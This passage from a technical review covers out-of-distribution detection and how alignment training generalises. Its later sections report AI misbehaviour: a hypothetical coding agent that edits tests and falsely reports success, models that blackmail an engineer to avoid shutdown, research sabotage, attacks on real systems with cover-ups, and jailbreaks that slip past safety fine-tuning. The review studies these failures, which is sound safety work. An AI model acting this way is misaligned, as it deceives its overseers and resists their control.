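All the estimators assume that the data near a point fill a smooth surface of a definite dimension. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, tested this for token embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent each token before a language model processes it. On a smooth surface, plotting the logarithm of the number of tokens within a distance r of a given token against the logarithm of r should give a straight line whose slope is the dimension. The researchers looked for bends in this line around each token.

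All four models tested (GPT-2, Llemma, Mistral and Pythia) showed statistically significant bends. The estimated dimension varied widely from token to token, and for GPT-2 the estimates formed at least three separate peaks. Three of the four models also failed a weaker test, which allows the slope to decrease with distance but not to increase. A very sharply curved surface could still fit the data, but it would be of little use for predicting how a model behaves nearby.

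Where the line bends, a token has one dimension at short range and another at longer range, so the LID depends on the number of neighbours even with unlimited data. A mix of dimensions also changes how many examples are needed to cover the data. If 99% of the data lie on a five-dimensional piece and 1% on a twelve-dimensional piece, the average dimension is 5.07. At a spacing of 0.1, covering the first piece takes about 100,000 examples and the second about a trillion.

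The objection is weaker for the representations that detectors usually use, because later layers transform the embeddings and combine them with context. Robinson and colleagues prove that irregularities can persist into a model's output under certain conditions, one of which is that enough of the output is collected, but they tested only the embeddings. *Less is More* found that dimension also varies widely between tokens in RoBERTa's last layer, but this variation is compatible with many smooth pieces of different dimensions.

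### No direct test on alignment data

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether LID can flag inputs outside a model's alignment training. Yung and colleagues measured prompts against public collections of harmless questions, Viswanathan and colleagues trained on labelled attacks, and *Less is More* compared whole collections of text.

The test would not be difficult to run. A researcher could use a model's safety training conversations as the reference set and estimate the LID of new conversations, including some with kinds of failure missing from the safety data. Feng and colleagues' benchmark already contains such failures. The researcher would set the threshold to flag 1% of familiar, safe conversations and compare LID's recall with that of nearest-neighbour distance on the same representations. The test set should also include harmless conversations of a new kind, such as the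 Swahili ones, to show whether the alarm responds to danger or only to novelty. The conversations should be similar in length, since length alone can change the estimate.

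## Why a detector can miss inputs that are new

A detector with a sensible distance measure and a carefully set threshold can still pass inputs of a kind the model never saw. Li and colleagues argue that better formulas will not fix this. A developer wants to know whether an input came from a different distribution, but a detector built on a trained model measures how far the input's representation lies from the training representations, or how unsure the model is about which label to give. These measurements often indicate correctly whether the input came from a different distribution, which is why such detectors do well on many benchmarks, but in some common cases they do not.

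### Features the network never learned

Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks to 95% accuracy, then tested it on dogs. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the dogs' representations overlapped almost entirely with the cats'. Fur and a face are enough to tell a cat from a truck, so the network did not need to learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog.

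A network can map some unfamiliar inputs onto the same features as familiar ones, so any score computed from those features will be the same for both. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) calls this feature collapse. The paper reports that regularising the feature space kept the unfamiliar inputs it tested apart from the familiar ones.

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, give a theoretical reason to expect collapse in narrow classifiers. Suppose each input x has two independent parts, class features that determine the label y and domain features that are the same throughout training. In a collection of chest X-rays, for example, being an X-ray is a domain feature. They model training as a search for the representation z that minimises

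I(x; z) − β I(z; y),

where I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another, and β sets the balance between the two terms. Storing the domain features raises the first term and does nothing for the second, since a constant can't help to predict the label. The best representation that still determines the label therefore contains no information about the domain.

Real networks don't compress this thoroughly, and low detection scores don't prove that the information is gone, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. But real networks do tend to compress in a similar way. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) describes Papyan and colleagues' finding that classifiers converge towards one point per class, and that the points for C classes span only C − 1 dimensions. In a three-class network that converged fully, a dog could differ from a cat in only two dimensions.

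To measure how much error comes from missing features, Li and colleagues used a test that a real developer could not run without examples of the new inputs:

1. Pass familiar and OOD images through a trained network and store their representations.
2. Train a linear classifier, the oracle, to tell the two groups apart.
3. Measure the oracle's AUROC on images held out from its training. The shortfall from 1 is the irreducible error.

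In tests on four networks trained on ImageNet, even the oracle, a linear classifier on last-layer features, could not separate the groups cleanly on the harder OOD collections. Calling this overlap "irreducible" is a little too strong, because a nonlinear classifier might separate groups that a linear one can't, and an earlier layer or a different network may contain the features that the last layer lacks.

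### Useful directions among irrelevant ones

Detectors usually do much worse than the oracle, so missing features explain only part of their errors. Much of the rest comes from directions that don't distinguish the new inputs but still add to the distance. In an earlier example, adding a thousand ordinary directions to one informative direction cut the AUROC from over 0.99 to about 0.65.

Li and colleagues estimated the size of this effect by finding the main directions of variation in the familiar and OOD images together. They kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave Mahalanobis distance the highest AUROC. This improved the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two vision transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap between Mahalanobis distance and the oracle. These figures are slightly optimistic because the researchers chose the number of directions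 using the same OOD collection they used to report the result.

The chosen directions did not transfer to other sources of new inputs. For one transformer, the 32 directions that helped detect ImageNet-OOD, a collection of objects outside ImageNet's thousand classes, made detection worse on photographs of textures and of plants and animals. To see why, suppose one new source differs from the training data only in direction 1, and another only in direction 2. A detector that uses only direction 1 may detect the first source perfectly, but it will have an AUROC of 0.5 on the second, no better than chance.

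Relative Mahalanobis distance is meant to cancel irrelevant directions using only familiar data. On the transformers, it detected new inputs little or no better than plain Mahalanobis distance, and sometimes worse.

Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, proves that if familiar and new inputs form Gaussian clouds of the same shape, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance depends only on how far apart their centres are in units of the data's spread, not on the direction of the shift. The detector therefore cannot give extra weight to the direction that matters.

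In a text example from the same paper, Balachandran fine-tuned RoBERTa on newsgroup posts, leaving out a group about Macintosh hardware. He or she then described each post by 77 numbers that summarise how its representation changes when parts of the network are switched off. A linear classifier trained on labels used these numbers to separate the Macintosh posts from familiar ones with an AUROC of 0.882, while Mahalanobis distance on the same numbers reached only 0.595. Distances on the ordinary representation did worse still. Saghir found a similar gap for ironic tweets, with an AUROC of 0.614 for a classifier trained on labels and 0.435 for distance using the same features.

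Mahalanobis distance may emphasise the wrong directions, since it gives the most weight to those in which the training data vary least. Balachandran found that in four settings, most of the difference between familiar and new inputs lay in high-variance directions. Moving the formula partway towards ordinary distance improved the AUROC in most settings, by up to 0.08. Li and colleagues saw the same effect on ImageNet. New inputs can differ in directions that never varied in training, as in Ord's cases of hyperpolation, but a developer cannot assume that they will.

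### Uncertainty about the label

Many detectors use the classifier's output instead of its representation, and flag inputs for which no label gets a high probability. The output depends on the same features, so these detectors also fail when features collapse. Another weakness is that they measure uncertainty about the label, which differs from uncertainty about whether the input came from the training distribution.

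Li and colleagues measured an AUROC of about 0.6 for separating ImageNet-OOD from only those ImageNet photographs that show several objects, which are familiar but hard to label. Classifiers were also so confident about unfamiliar pictures of striped textures that uncertainty scores detected them no better than chance.

Across 14 networks and three OOD collections, with thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images, the classifier's highest probability missed an average of 66.5% of the OOD images. Three other uncertainty scores also missed over 60%. The scores did worse on BART, a language model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, missing 95% to 96% of sentence pairs based on image captions and 83% to 88% of pairs adapted from questions about Wikipedia. Missing the caption pairs may not be a problem, because the task is the same and BART may have judged many of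 them correctly.

Researchers have proposed several remedies, and Li and colleagues tested the main ones.

Ensembles and Bayesian methods measure disagreement among models that fit the training data. Li and colleagues object that this disagreement shrinks as familiar data accumulate, even though new kinds of input can still appear. When they trained a final linear layer to recognise three classes, detection got worse with more data. Their argument is less convincing for flexible networks, because two models can agree everywhere on the support and still disagree outside it (see the section on guarantees). Even unlimited familiar data may therefore leave some disagreement.

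**Outlier exposure** trains the classifier to be unsure about a collection of outside images. It improved detection on most collections of new classes, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from those outside images. It also lowered accuracy by over 10% on altered images of familiar classes, such as blurred photographs, which the classifier should still label correctly.

An extra class for "anything else" works if the developer can anticipate what other inputs the model will receive. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, and used cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network recognised that bottles and cans belonged to neither familiar class, but had trouble with hamsters and mice.

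Larger models miss fewer new inputs, but the improvement is slow. On ImageNet-OOD, a detector using the classifier's highest probability missed 83% of images with a small network and 56% with the largest version of DINOv2, a vision model pretrained on images from the internet. A detector using the best uncertainty score for the larger model still missed 45%. That model's irreducible error was over 5%, and a large gap remained between the best detector and the oracle.

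### A better model of the training data can be a worse detector

A generative model trained on the familiar data estimates how probable each input is, but improving that estimate can make detection worse. In the earlier example from Li and colleagues, familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and new ones follow a bell curve centred on 2. Suppose the detector fits its own bell curve, equally wide and centred on μ, and flags inputs that have low density under it.

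The most accurate model has μ = 0. It ranks inputs by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of about 0.86. As μ moves towards minus infinity, the model describes the data increasingly badly, but its ranking approaches one that treats larger numbers as more suspicious. This is the best possible ranking here, with an AUROC of about 0.92. To choose such a μ, the developer has to know that the new inputs are on the right.

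Density can also reflect distinctions that are irrelevant to the task. Suppose a training set has equal numbers of dogs and cats, but the dogs come from 1,000 breeds and the cats from 10. Each dog breed is then on average 100 times rarer than each cat breed, so a model that captures the frequency of every breed will rate dogs as far more suspicious than cats. The model needs to ignore breeds if the goal is to detect other species, but not if the goal is to detect new breeds.

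### What familiar examples can teach a detector

These failures concern particular methods, so a better method might still succeed. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) study the conditions under which some algorithm could succeed. Their learner sees only familiar examples and has to choose a rule that accepts or flags each new input. They call the task learnable if, for every pair of familiar and new distributions under consideration, the learner's error approaches that of the best available rule as the number of examples grows.

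They prove that this requires a condition on the rules. If α is the share of new inputs in deployment, then for every α,

lowest overall error = (1 − α) × lowest error on familiar inputs + α × lowest error on new inputs.

A single rule must be able to do as well on both familiar and new inputs as the best rule for each kind alone.

The condition fails when familiar and new inputs overlap. Suppose familiar inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and new ones between 0.8 and 1.8. Accepting everything gives no errors on familiar inputs, and flagging everything gives none on new inputs, so the right-hand side is zero. But any single rule will make errors on the inputs between 0.8 and 1, which make up 20% of each group. The table gives the overall error of two rules that both accept everything below 0.8 and flag everything above 1.

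| Share of new inputs | Accept 0.8 to 1 | Flag 0.8 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 18% |
| 90% | 18% | 2% |

Some error is unavoidable in both rows. The learner can't even be sure of matching the better rule, because its training examples look the same whether new inputs will make up 10% or 90% of the traffic. Choosing between the two rules at random gives an expected error of 10% in both cases. Additional examples of familiar inputs don't help, even if the developer knows both distributions exactly.

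Fang and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can succeed for all pairs of distributions unless all the available rules flag the same inputs. They prove a similar result for the AUROC. Even if the two supports must be disjoint, no algorithm can succeed for all pairs, at least for rules with a finite VC dimension that can accept infinitely many inputs. They infer that developers should not expect one detector to work everywhere.

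Detection is provably learnable if there are only finitely many possible inputs, the supports of the training data and the new inputs are disjoint, and the learner can choose almost any rule. Formally, this result covers text of limited length. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10^5,000 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, and no training set will contain more than a tiny fraction of them.

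Fang and colleagues' definition requires a fixed number of examples, chosen in advance, to be enough for every pair of distributions. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) also consider a weaker requirement, non-uniform learning, in which the learner may collect as many examples as it needs for the distribution at hand.

A detector can miss new inputs even when the distributions of familiar and new inputs have disjoint supports. Any finite sample leaves gaps, which doesn't show whether inputs there are familiar or new. Garov and Chaudhuri show that if a fraction α of inputs is new, no learner can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α) for every such pair of distributions. When 10% of inputs are new, that limit is 9%, barely below the 10% error from accepting every input.

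Stronger assumptions make detection possible:

- If every new input is more than a known distance τ from the familiar support, the learner can accept whatever lies within τ of a training example and flag the rest. It never accepts a new input, and its false alarms decline as examples accumulate.
- If the supports are disjoint and one of the two densities can change only gradually, by a known limit, similar methods work.
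- If the familiar support is convex, disjoint from the new one, and has a density, the learner can accept the convex hull of the training examples.

The first method is a nearest-neighbour detector with k = 1, so the theorem gives some support to common practice. It also shows that the practice relies on τ, which is no easier to find than the constant L in the locality assumption.

A detector that eventually succeeds may also need a very large number of examples first. Suppose familiar inputs fill a 40-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and τ is 1. With 90,000 examples, the balls of radius τ cover at most 0.03% of the cube, so the detector flags at least 99.97% of familiar inputs. The hull method would need about 10^33 examples to enclose most of a 100-dimensional cube.

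### Pretrained representations keep more features

The strongest practical reply is to use a representation that keeps more information about the input. A narrow classifier discards whatever its labels don't require, but a model pretrained on varied data should keep much more. Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, tested this with RoBERTa by measuring Mahalanobis distance before and after fine-tuning the model to classify texts. Yang and colleagues made a similar comparison with DINOv2 and nearest-neighbour distance on ten image collections, each from a single domain such as satellite images or diseased leaves. The table gives average AUROCs.

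| Model | New domain | New classes in the same domain |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, pretrained | 0.999 | 0.550 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.963 | 0.877 |
| DINOv2, pretrained | 0.996 | 0.651 |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned | 0.910 | 0.758 |

For RoBERTa, the first column averages seven tests on a classifier of newsgroup posts, and the second reports a single test with unseen categories of news. According to Uppaal and colleagues, the score on new domains is lower after fine-tuning because fine-tuning breaks up the domain clusters described earlier. Pretrained features are excellent for detecting a change of domain but poor for detecting a new class within one. On the unseen news categories, nearest-neighbour distance did better than Mahalanobis distance, with an AUROC of 0.816 before fine-tuning and 0.925 after it.

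Yang and colleagues suggest using both representations in turn. The first stage flags inputs that are far from the training data in the pretrained representation, and the second applies an ordinary detector to the fine-tuned one. For DINOv2, this gave AUROCs of 0.990 for new domains and 0.739 for new classes. The combination reversed the loss in detection performance caused by fine-tuning but did not make new classes easier to detect.

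Pretraining may help a detector partly because the pretraining data included inputs similar to the new ones. Li and colleagues found that AUROC jumped for models pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, which is also the source of the ImageNet-OOD images. However, pretrained DINOv2 also separated colon tissue from chest X-rays almost perfectly, and Yang and colleagues describe both domains as new to the model.

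### A partial detector can still be useful

The impossibility theorems rule out a detector that works for every possible new source, but not one that catches many of the inputs a developer will encounter. In the example with overlapping intervals, the best ranking has an AUROC of 0.98, although every rule makes some errors.

The gap in AUROC between detectors and labelled classifiers is also often small. It was between 0.02 and 0.10 in most of Balachandran's tests with new inputs close to the familiar ones, and 0.001 when a classifier of small photographs was shown house numbers. Some of the error can be fixed without OOD examples. Müller and Hein scaled representations to equal length, which made Mahalanobis distance better than nearest-neighbour distance in every case they considered.

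Faulty tests can also exaggerate the problem. Balachandran investigated a detector with an AUROC of 0.326 on scanned office documents. The test labeled memos as OOD, but the model had been trained and the detector fitted on data that included memos, so the detector had correctly scored them as familiar. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the model, the AUROC rose to 0.911. This mistake would be easy to make with a language model whose training data are secret or too large to search.

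Whether a partial detector is good enough depends on which inputs it misses. Missing mostly harmless variations does little damage, and Li and colleagues argue that a model should often handle mild changes instead of flagging them. But a high average AUROC is little reason to trust a detector if most of the inputs it misses are dangerous.

### From image classifiers to language models

Feature collapse is probably less severe in a large language model than in a three-class image network. Predicting the next token of almost any text requires information about its language, subject and style, so pretraining should tend to preserve these features. Later training on narrow data could still weaken them, as it did in RoBERTa, but it doesn't necessarily erase them. For example, Feng and colleagues' distance detector could still identify Swahili as new from their safety classifier's representations.

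Irrelevant directions could be a bigger problem for language models, because a representation that keeps more features can vary in more ways unrelated to safety. When an assistant tells a user that a failed call to an outside program worked, the conversation may be ordinary in language, topic and tone, and unusual only in the mismatch between the program's output and the reply. This resembles a new class within a familiar domain, where pretrained features did worst. Guard models have similar trouble with kinds of failure held out of their training.

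The evidence from text comes from small models. BART and RoBERTa have at most a few hundred million parameters, and the largest model in Saghir's study has 4 billion. These studies used a labelled task or a set of normal examples as the familiar data, so they don't show how well a detector would recognise the limits of an assistant's alignment training.

A researcher could run the oracle test on an assistant by training a linear classifier to separate its alignment conversations from conversations with a new kind of failure, then comparing the classifier with a distance score on the same representations. If both did badly, the developer would need another layer or another model. If only the distance score did badly, the representations would contain the information, and the developer could train a classifier on labelled examples to use it, but only for kinds of failure that someone had already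 thought to collect.

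## How alignment training carries over to new situations

A new kind of input that a detector misses does harm only if the model handles it badly. Many such inputs differ from the alignment training data but resemble the pretraining data, so the model has the knowledge to respond effectively. Whether it also responds acceptably depends on how far the behaviour it learned in alignment training carries over.

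### Skills that reach further than safety training

*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) credits Wei and colleagues (2023) with the idea of mismatched generalisation. A model gets its capabilities from broad pretraining data and its safe behaviour from a much smaller and less varied dataset, so its skills may extend to requests that its safety training doesn't cover. For example, safety datasets are generally in English, although the model can read many other languages.

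As a simplification, the chance of a harmful answer is c × (1 − r), where c is the chance that a model can carry out a harmful request in a given form and r is the chance that it refuses a request it could carry out. The risk is greatest when c is high and r is low. The values in the table are invented.

| Form of the request | c | r | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common in the safety data | 99% | 99% | 1% |
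| Common in pretraining, absent from the safety data | 90% | 40% | 54% |
| Rare in both | 5% | 0% | 5% |

The most unfamiliar requests are fairly safe here because the model can't do much with them. The failure rate therefore doesn't necessarily rise steadily with distance from the safety data, and a detector that flagged only extreme inputs would miss the most dangerous ones.

### What safety fine-tuning changes inside a model

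It is hard to find an input that is certainly in a commercial model's pretraining data but outside its safety data. Jain and colleagues avoided this problem by training small language models on artificial inputs. Each input names an operation and gives a string of symbols to perform it on, and only some combinations are unsafe. In their analogy, asking a model to design a cycle or give the history of bombs is harmless, but asking it to design a bomb is not. Safety fine-tuning taught the models to answer unsafe combinations with a fixed refusal symbol and to keep following the other instructions.

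Some operations had two names, only one of which appeared in the safety data. Unsafe requests that used the other name often avoided refusal. On one of the fine-tuned models, success rates for the kinds of jailbreak tested ranged from 31.5% to 97.2%, and the rate for these requests fell within that range.

To find out why, Jain and colleagues examined the change ΔW that safety fine-tuning made to a layer's weights. Suppose ΔW responds to a single direction v. It then adds

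σ (v · a) u

to the layer's output, where a is the incoming representation, u is the direction of the added signal and σ is its strength. If an unsafe request has a component of 0.9 along v, the layer adds a strong signal that later layers can turn into a refusal. A safe request with a component of 0.05 passes almost unchanged. But a harmful request in an unfamiliar form may also have a component of only 0.05, and the model then treats it much as it did before safety fine-tuning.

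The real changes looked much like this, with a few directions that responded mainly to unsafe inputs. Safe and unsafe inputs formed separate clusters, especially in later layers, and the researchers saw similar clusters in Llama-2 and Llama-3 chat models. They also scaled up the change, using W + αΔW with α above 1. This made the model trained with the weakest fine-tuning method more resistant to jailbreaks while preserving its performance on safe inputs, which is good evidence that ΔW causes the refusals.

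Successful jailbreaks had representations close to those of safe requests, partly because the researchers analysed only the jailbreaks that worked. Distance-based detectors would still misclassify these jailbreaks as ordinary safe requests.

Safety fine-tuning also made the models' outputs less sensitive to small changes around unsafe inputs and more sensitive around safe ones. The constant L in the locality assumption therefore varies across inputs. A developer who estimated it from requests that the model refuses could get a value too low for other requests.

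### A wrong goal that fits the training data

Safety training can also fail to carry over because the model learned something slightly different from what its developers intended. In goal misgeneralisation, a model keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal that merely coincided with the intended one during training.

Suppose developers train an agent to write programs and reward it when a program passes a set of tests. In every training task, the tests are correct and the agent cannot change them. Aiming for a correct program and aiming to pass the tests therefore earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't favor either goal. After deployment, the agent gets a task in which one test has the wrong expected answer and the agent can edit the test file. An agent that aims for a correct program leaves the test alone and reports the problem, while one that aims to pass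 the tests changes the expected answer and reports that everything passes.

The agent's skills carried over, since it understood the code and found the right line. If 2% of deployed tasks are like this one, the agent fails on that 2%, even if it made no errors on 10,000 training tasks. A distance score may miss such a task, because it differs from the training tasks only in a condition that never varied among them.

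Reward hacking can look like a failure of alignment training to carry over to a new situation. In reward hacking, though, training itself rewarded the cheating, for example because some training tasks let the agent edit the tests. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) includes a test with coding problems whose requirements are impossible to meet, so a model can pass only by cheating. A high rate of cheating would show that the model's behaviour is wrong, but not whether training rewarded cheating or alignment training failed to carry over.

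### When chat training meets tools

The best-documented case of alignment training falling short involves agents, which use tools such as email on their own instead of chatting with a user. In one test, a model managed a fictional company's email. The emails showed that an engineer was about to shut the model down and was having an affair. Models from several companies, including Anthropic's Claude 4 family, sometimes blackmailed the engineer.

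Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations for the model's blackmail. Training for good behaviour might have encouraged it by accident, training for capabilities might have done so, or safety training might not have covered such situations. They conclude that the gap in coverage was largely responsible. Nearly all the safety data for Claude 4 were chats without tools, which had been enough while people used the models mostly for chat. The researchers think that, without relevant training, the model treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI character in fiction might.

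In a related test about sabotaging research, misbehaviour was frequent when the AI was named Claude and became more common when the name was changed to a randomly chosen one. This suggests that some of the safety training's effect depended on the Claude character. Misbehaviour declined during later reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and training strengthens those that earn high rewards. This is evidence against the explanations based on existing training, at least for the training mixes in the experiment.

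The researchers also added tool descriptions and more varied background instructions to the chat data, leaving users' requests unchanged. The tools were never useful for the request, yet the model improved faster on the agent tests when training included these altered chats. The gain was small but statistically significant. The presence of tool descriptions, which should have no bearing on ethics, apparently affected how well the training carried over.

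### Near copies of a test, and lessons from further away

The obvious fix was to train on situations like those in the tests. Kutasov and colleagues generated thousands of honeypots, scenarios that offer a model an unethical way to reach its goal, and kept about 10,000 responses in which the model declined. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on these responses reduced its average rate of misbehaviour on tests for blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, but only from 22% to 15%.

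They then generated new responses by giving the model extra instructions about honesty, openness and deferring to humans, and removed these instructions before training. Every response in both datasets avoided the honeypot, but the new ones more often explained the ethical reasons for doing so. Misbehaviour fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

In another dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice, and there are no honeypots for the AI. Claude drafted each reply and then rewrote it to match the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Training on this dataset's 3 million tokens produced the same improvement as training on the 85 million tokens in the larger honeypot set. The table shows how much the replies mattered in both datasets.

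| Training conversations | Weaker replies | Improved replies |
|---|---|---|
| Near copies of the tests | 15% | 3% |
| Ethical advice to users | 19% | about 1% |

The two rows are not perfectly comparable, because the researchers improved the replies by different methods. For example, the weaker advice replies already came from a model instructed to follow the constitution, and lacked only the final rewrite. But in both cases the quality of the replies affected the test results more than their resemblance to the tests did.

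The researchers also ran a broader automated audit of the models' behaviour, in which training on honeypots did not reduce misbehaviour and the model trained on advice did best overall. They report a similar pattern in released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on honeypots, almost never used blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. The two models differ in other ways too, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments.

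Training on near copies of a test's dilemmas also makes the test misleading. Suppose a model faces ten equally common kinds of dilemma and misbehaves in 20% of each, but its developer can test only one kind. If training on copies cuts the rate to 1% for that kind and changes nothing else, the rate on the test falls twentyfold, while the overall rate falls only from 20% to 18.1%.

The best results on the honeypot tests are probably a little inflated, because Kutasov and colleagues tried many variants of their datasets and measured them all on those tests. How far the advice data were from the tests is also debatable. The formats differed, since in the advice data a user asks for help and the AI has no tools. But many of the users could reach a reasonable goal by breaking rules or avoiding oversight, which is close to the theme of the honeypots. The two datasets would therefore be far apart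 in a representation organised by format but might be close together in one organised by moral theme.

### Documents about how AIs behave

Developers can also train a model on ordinary-looking documents instead of conversations. Kutasov and colleagues tried this with articles about Claude's constitution and fictional stories in which AIs behave admirably, none written to resemble the honeypot tests. Training on a large set of these documents reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In separate experiments with a smaller Claude model, the benefit of documents about the constitution lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

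A rate of 19% is still high, and the models did not fully adopt what they had read. They answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe. Even Claude Opus 4.5 had this gap, though it scored 0% on the blackmail-type tests after training that combined several of these methods.

OpenAI had less success with a similar idea. Its researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents, about 340 million tokens, in which AIs face a choice and behave well. They trained a second copy on documents in which AIs behave badly, and gave a third copy neither set. All three then went through the same training in mathematics, coding and related reasoning, with no safety training.

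The content of the documents mattered less as the tests became less like them. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies scored in the expected order. The gap was smaller on textbook questions, which were slightly less like the documents. The copies trained on good and bad behaviour scored about the same on five of the seven chat tests, and the copy trained on bad behaviour did better on one of the other two. On tasks with tools, the three copies did not differ significantly on average.

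In the chat tests, models given either kind of document scored at least as well as models given none. OpenAI suggests that reading about alignment failures, even when they are described approvingly, may make those failures more salient to the model and so help it learn good behaviour later.

It is not clear why the two companies' results differ so much. OpenAI's documents also explained why the AI had rejected the alternative, so including reasons isn't enough. OpenAI suggests that 340 million tokens may have been too few, but Kutasov and colleagues saw a significant effect from 14 million tokens of stories, measured before any reinforcement learning. Later training may be the more important difference. Anthropic followed its documents with reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness, which could have built on them, while OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the documents' effect.

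Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, also found that documents can shape what models learn from later training. They trained models on documents discussing a specification of how the model should behave, then applied alignment fine-tuning. Two models with identical fine-tuning could generalise to different values, depending on which specification the earlier documents had discussed.

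### Repairing known failures and shaping character

Training can carry over well when developers know which failure they want to fix. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 devised training methods for ten failures, including deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a target model for about half an hour on one processor and tried to improve the model's scores on public safety benchmarks.

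The best methods significantly reduced the failures they targeted. They also beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The improvement carried over to a benchmark that the agents had not optimised, to audits with longer conversations, and to models up to 4.7 times larger. This is strong evidence that a repair can work beyond the examples that guided it. But the study's researchers chose failures that already had good benchmarks. A method that reduced deception was therefore tested on more deception, and its success does not show how the model would behave when faced with a kind of failure nobody had described.

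Lindsey (2026), of Anthropic's interpretability team, is less optimistic, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training in general "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

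These views are compatible. A method can reduce deception on every available test while the model still fails to show a general trait, such as integrity, in some unfamiliar setting. A general trait has to hold in far more kinds of situations, and developers can test only some of them.

### Reward models and unfamiliar answers

The signal used in alignment training can also become unreliable on new inputs. Developers often train a reward model to score answers by how well they match human preferences, then train the assistant to produce high-scoring answers. As the assistant changes, its answers may become unlike those the reward model learned from.

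In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested a small, openly available reward model on pairs of summaries. The model had to pick the summary people preferred, so guessing would be right half the time. The researchers made some inputs unfamiliar by translating the English source texts (the prompts), the summaries (the answers) or both into French, Spanish and German.

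They also measured calibration, or how well the model's confidence matched its accuracy. If the model is 80% confident in each of 100 pairs but gets only 70 right, its confidence is 10 percentage points too high. The calibration error is the average size of such gaps, weighted by the number of pairs at each level of confidence.

| Inputs | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| All in English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
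| Translated prompts | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| Translated answers | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Both translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating both the prompts and the answers cut the model's advantage over guessing by about a third. Unfamiliar answers caused most of this loss and also made the model's confidence less reliable. Unfamiliar prompts barely affected accuracy and slightly improved calibration.

Accuracy also stayed well above 50%, which is a partial success. LeVine and colleagues suggest that pretraining on many languages gave the model representations shared across languages, so preferences learned from English partly carried over. Broad pretraining can therefore help alignment training carry over to new situations, as well as give a model abilities in situations that alignment training didn't cover.

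For finer control, the researchers inserted, deleted or replaced a growing share of the words. Accuracy fell as the damage increased. With slight damage to the answers, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the reward model was overconfident. When the answers were badly garbled, its confidence fell too, and it was better calibrated than on normal text. Slightly unfamiliar answers may therefore be more dangerous than nonsense, because the model's confidence falls too little to reflect its loss of accuracy. The results for heavy damage should be treated with caution, since the original human preference may no longer apply to a garbled pair.

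Prompts had surprisingly little effect, even when every word was random. The quality of a summary depends on its source text, but this model may have scored summaries largely without regard to the source.

In Anthropic's honeypot experiments, Kutasov and colleagues selected training responses with the preference model they used in alignment training. The results were even worse than when a language model checked only that each response avoided the honeypot. They believe the preference model was poorly calibrated about good behaviour in these situations. Like Claude, it had apparently not learned enough about them.

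### Narrow training with broad effects

Bad behaviour can also carry over to new situations. In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it misbehave in many unrelated situations. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, credit Betley and colleagues (2025) with revealing the problem and examine which kinds of data cause it.

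Researchers fine-tuned two openly available models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, on questions about health, careers or car maintenance. In some datasets, the answers came from a model instructed to be malicious, to flatter the user or to make things up. A comparison dataset from earlier research on emergent misalignment contained incorrect advice without any particular character. Another language model judged the fine-tuned models' answers to a wide range of questions, and counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed clear intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

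Su and colleagues found that training on malicious answers produced much more misalignment than training on incorrect advice, which left misalignment near zero. Character traits learned from training on one topic, such as car maintenance, also appeared in answers about other topics. Malice appeared more weakly in these tests than flattery and fabrication. The models' scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed after training on malicious answers but fell after training on incorrect advice. The researchers conclude that the models had learned a general disposition rather than a collection of wrong facts.

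The near-zero result shows that narrow training doesn't always change behavior more broadly. The incorrect-advice training may still have been harmful, since the judge didn't count answers that were merely wrong. The experiments also used fairly small models, and larger ones might respond differently to the same data.

### What this means for locality

In the bounds on failure rates, the locality assumption means that a finished model behaves similarly on similar inputs. People also use "locality" to mean that a training example mainly affects behaviour on inputs close to it. Emergent misalignment is strong evidence against this claim about training, but it doesn't contradict the claim about finished models. For example, a model that behaved equally maliciously on every input would satisfy the Lipschitz condition with L = 0.

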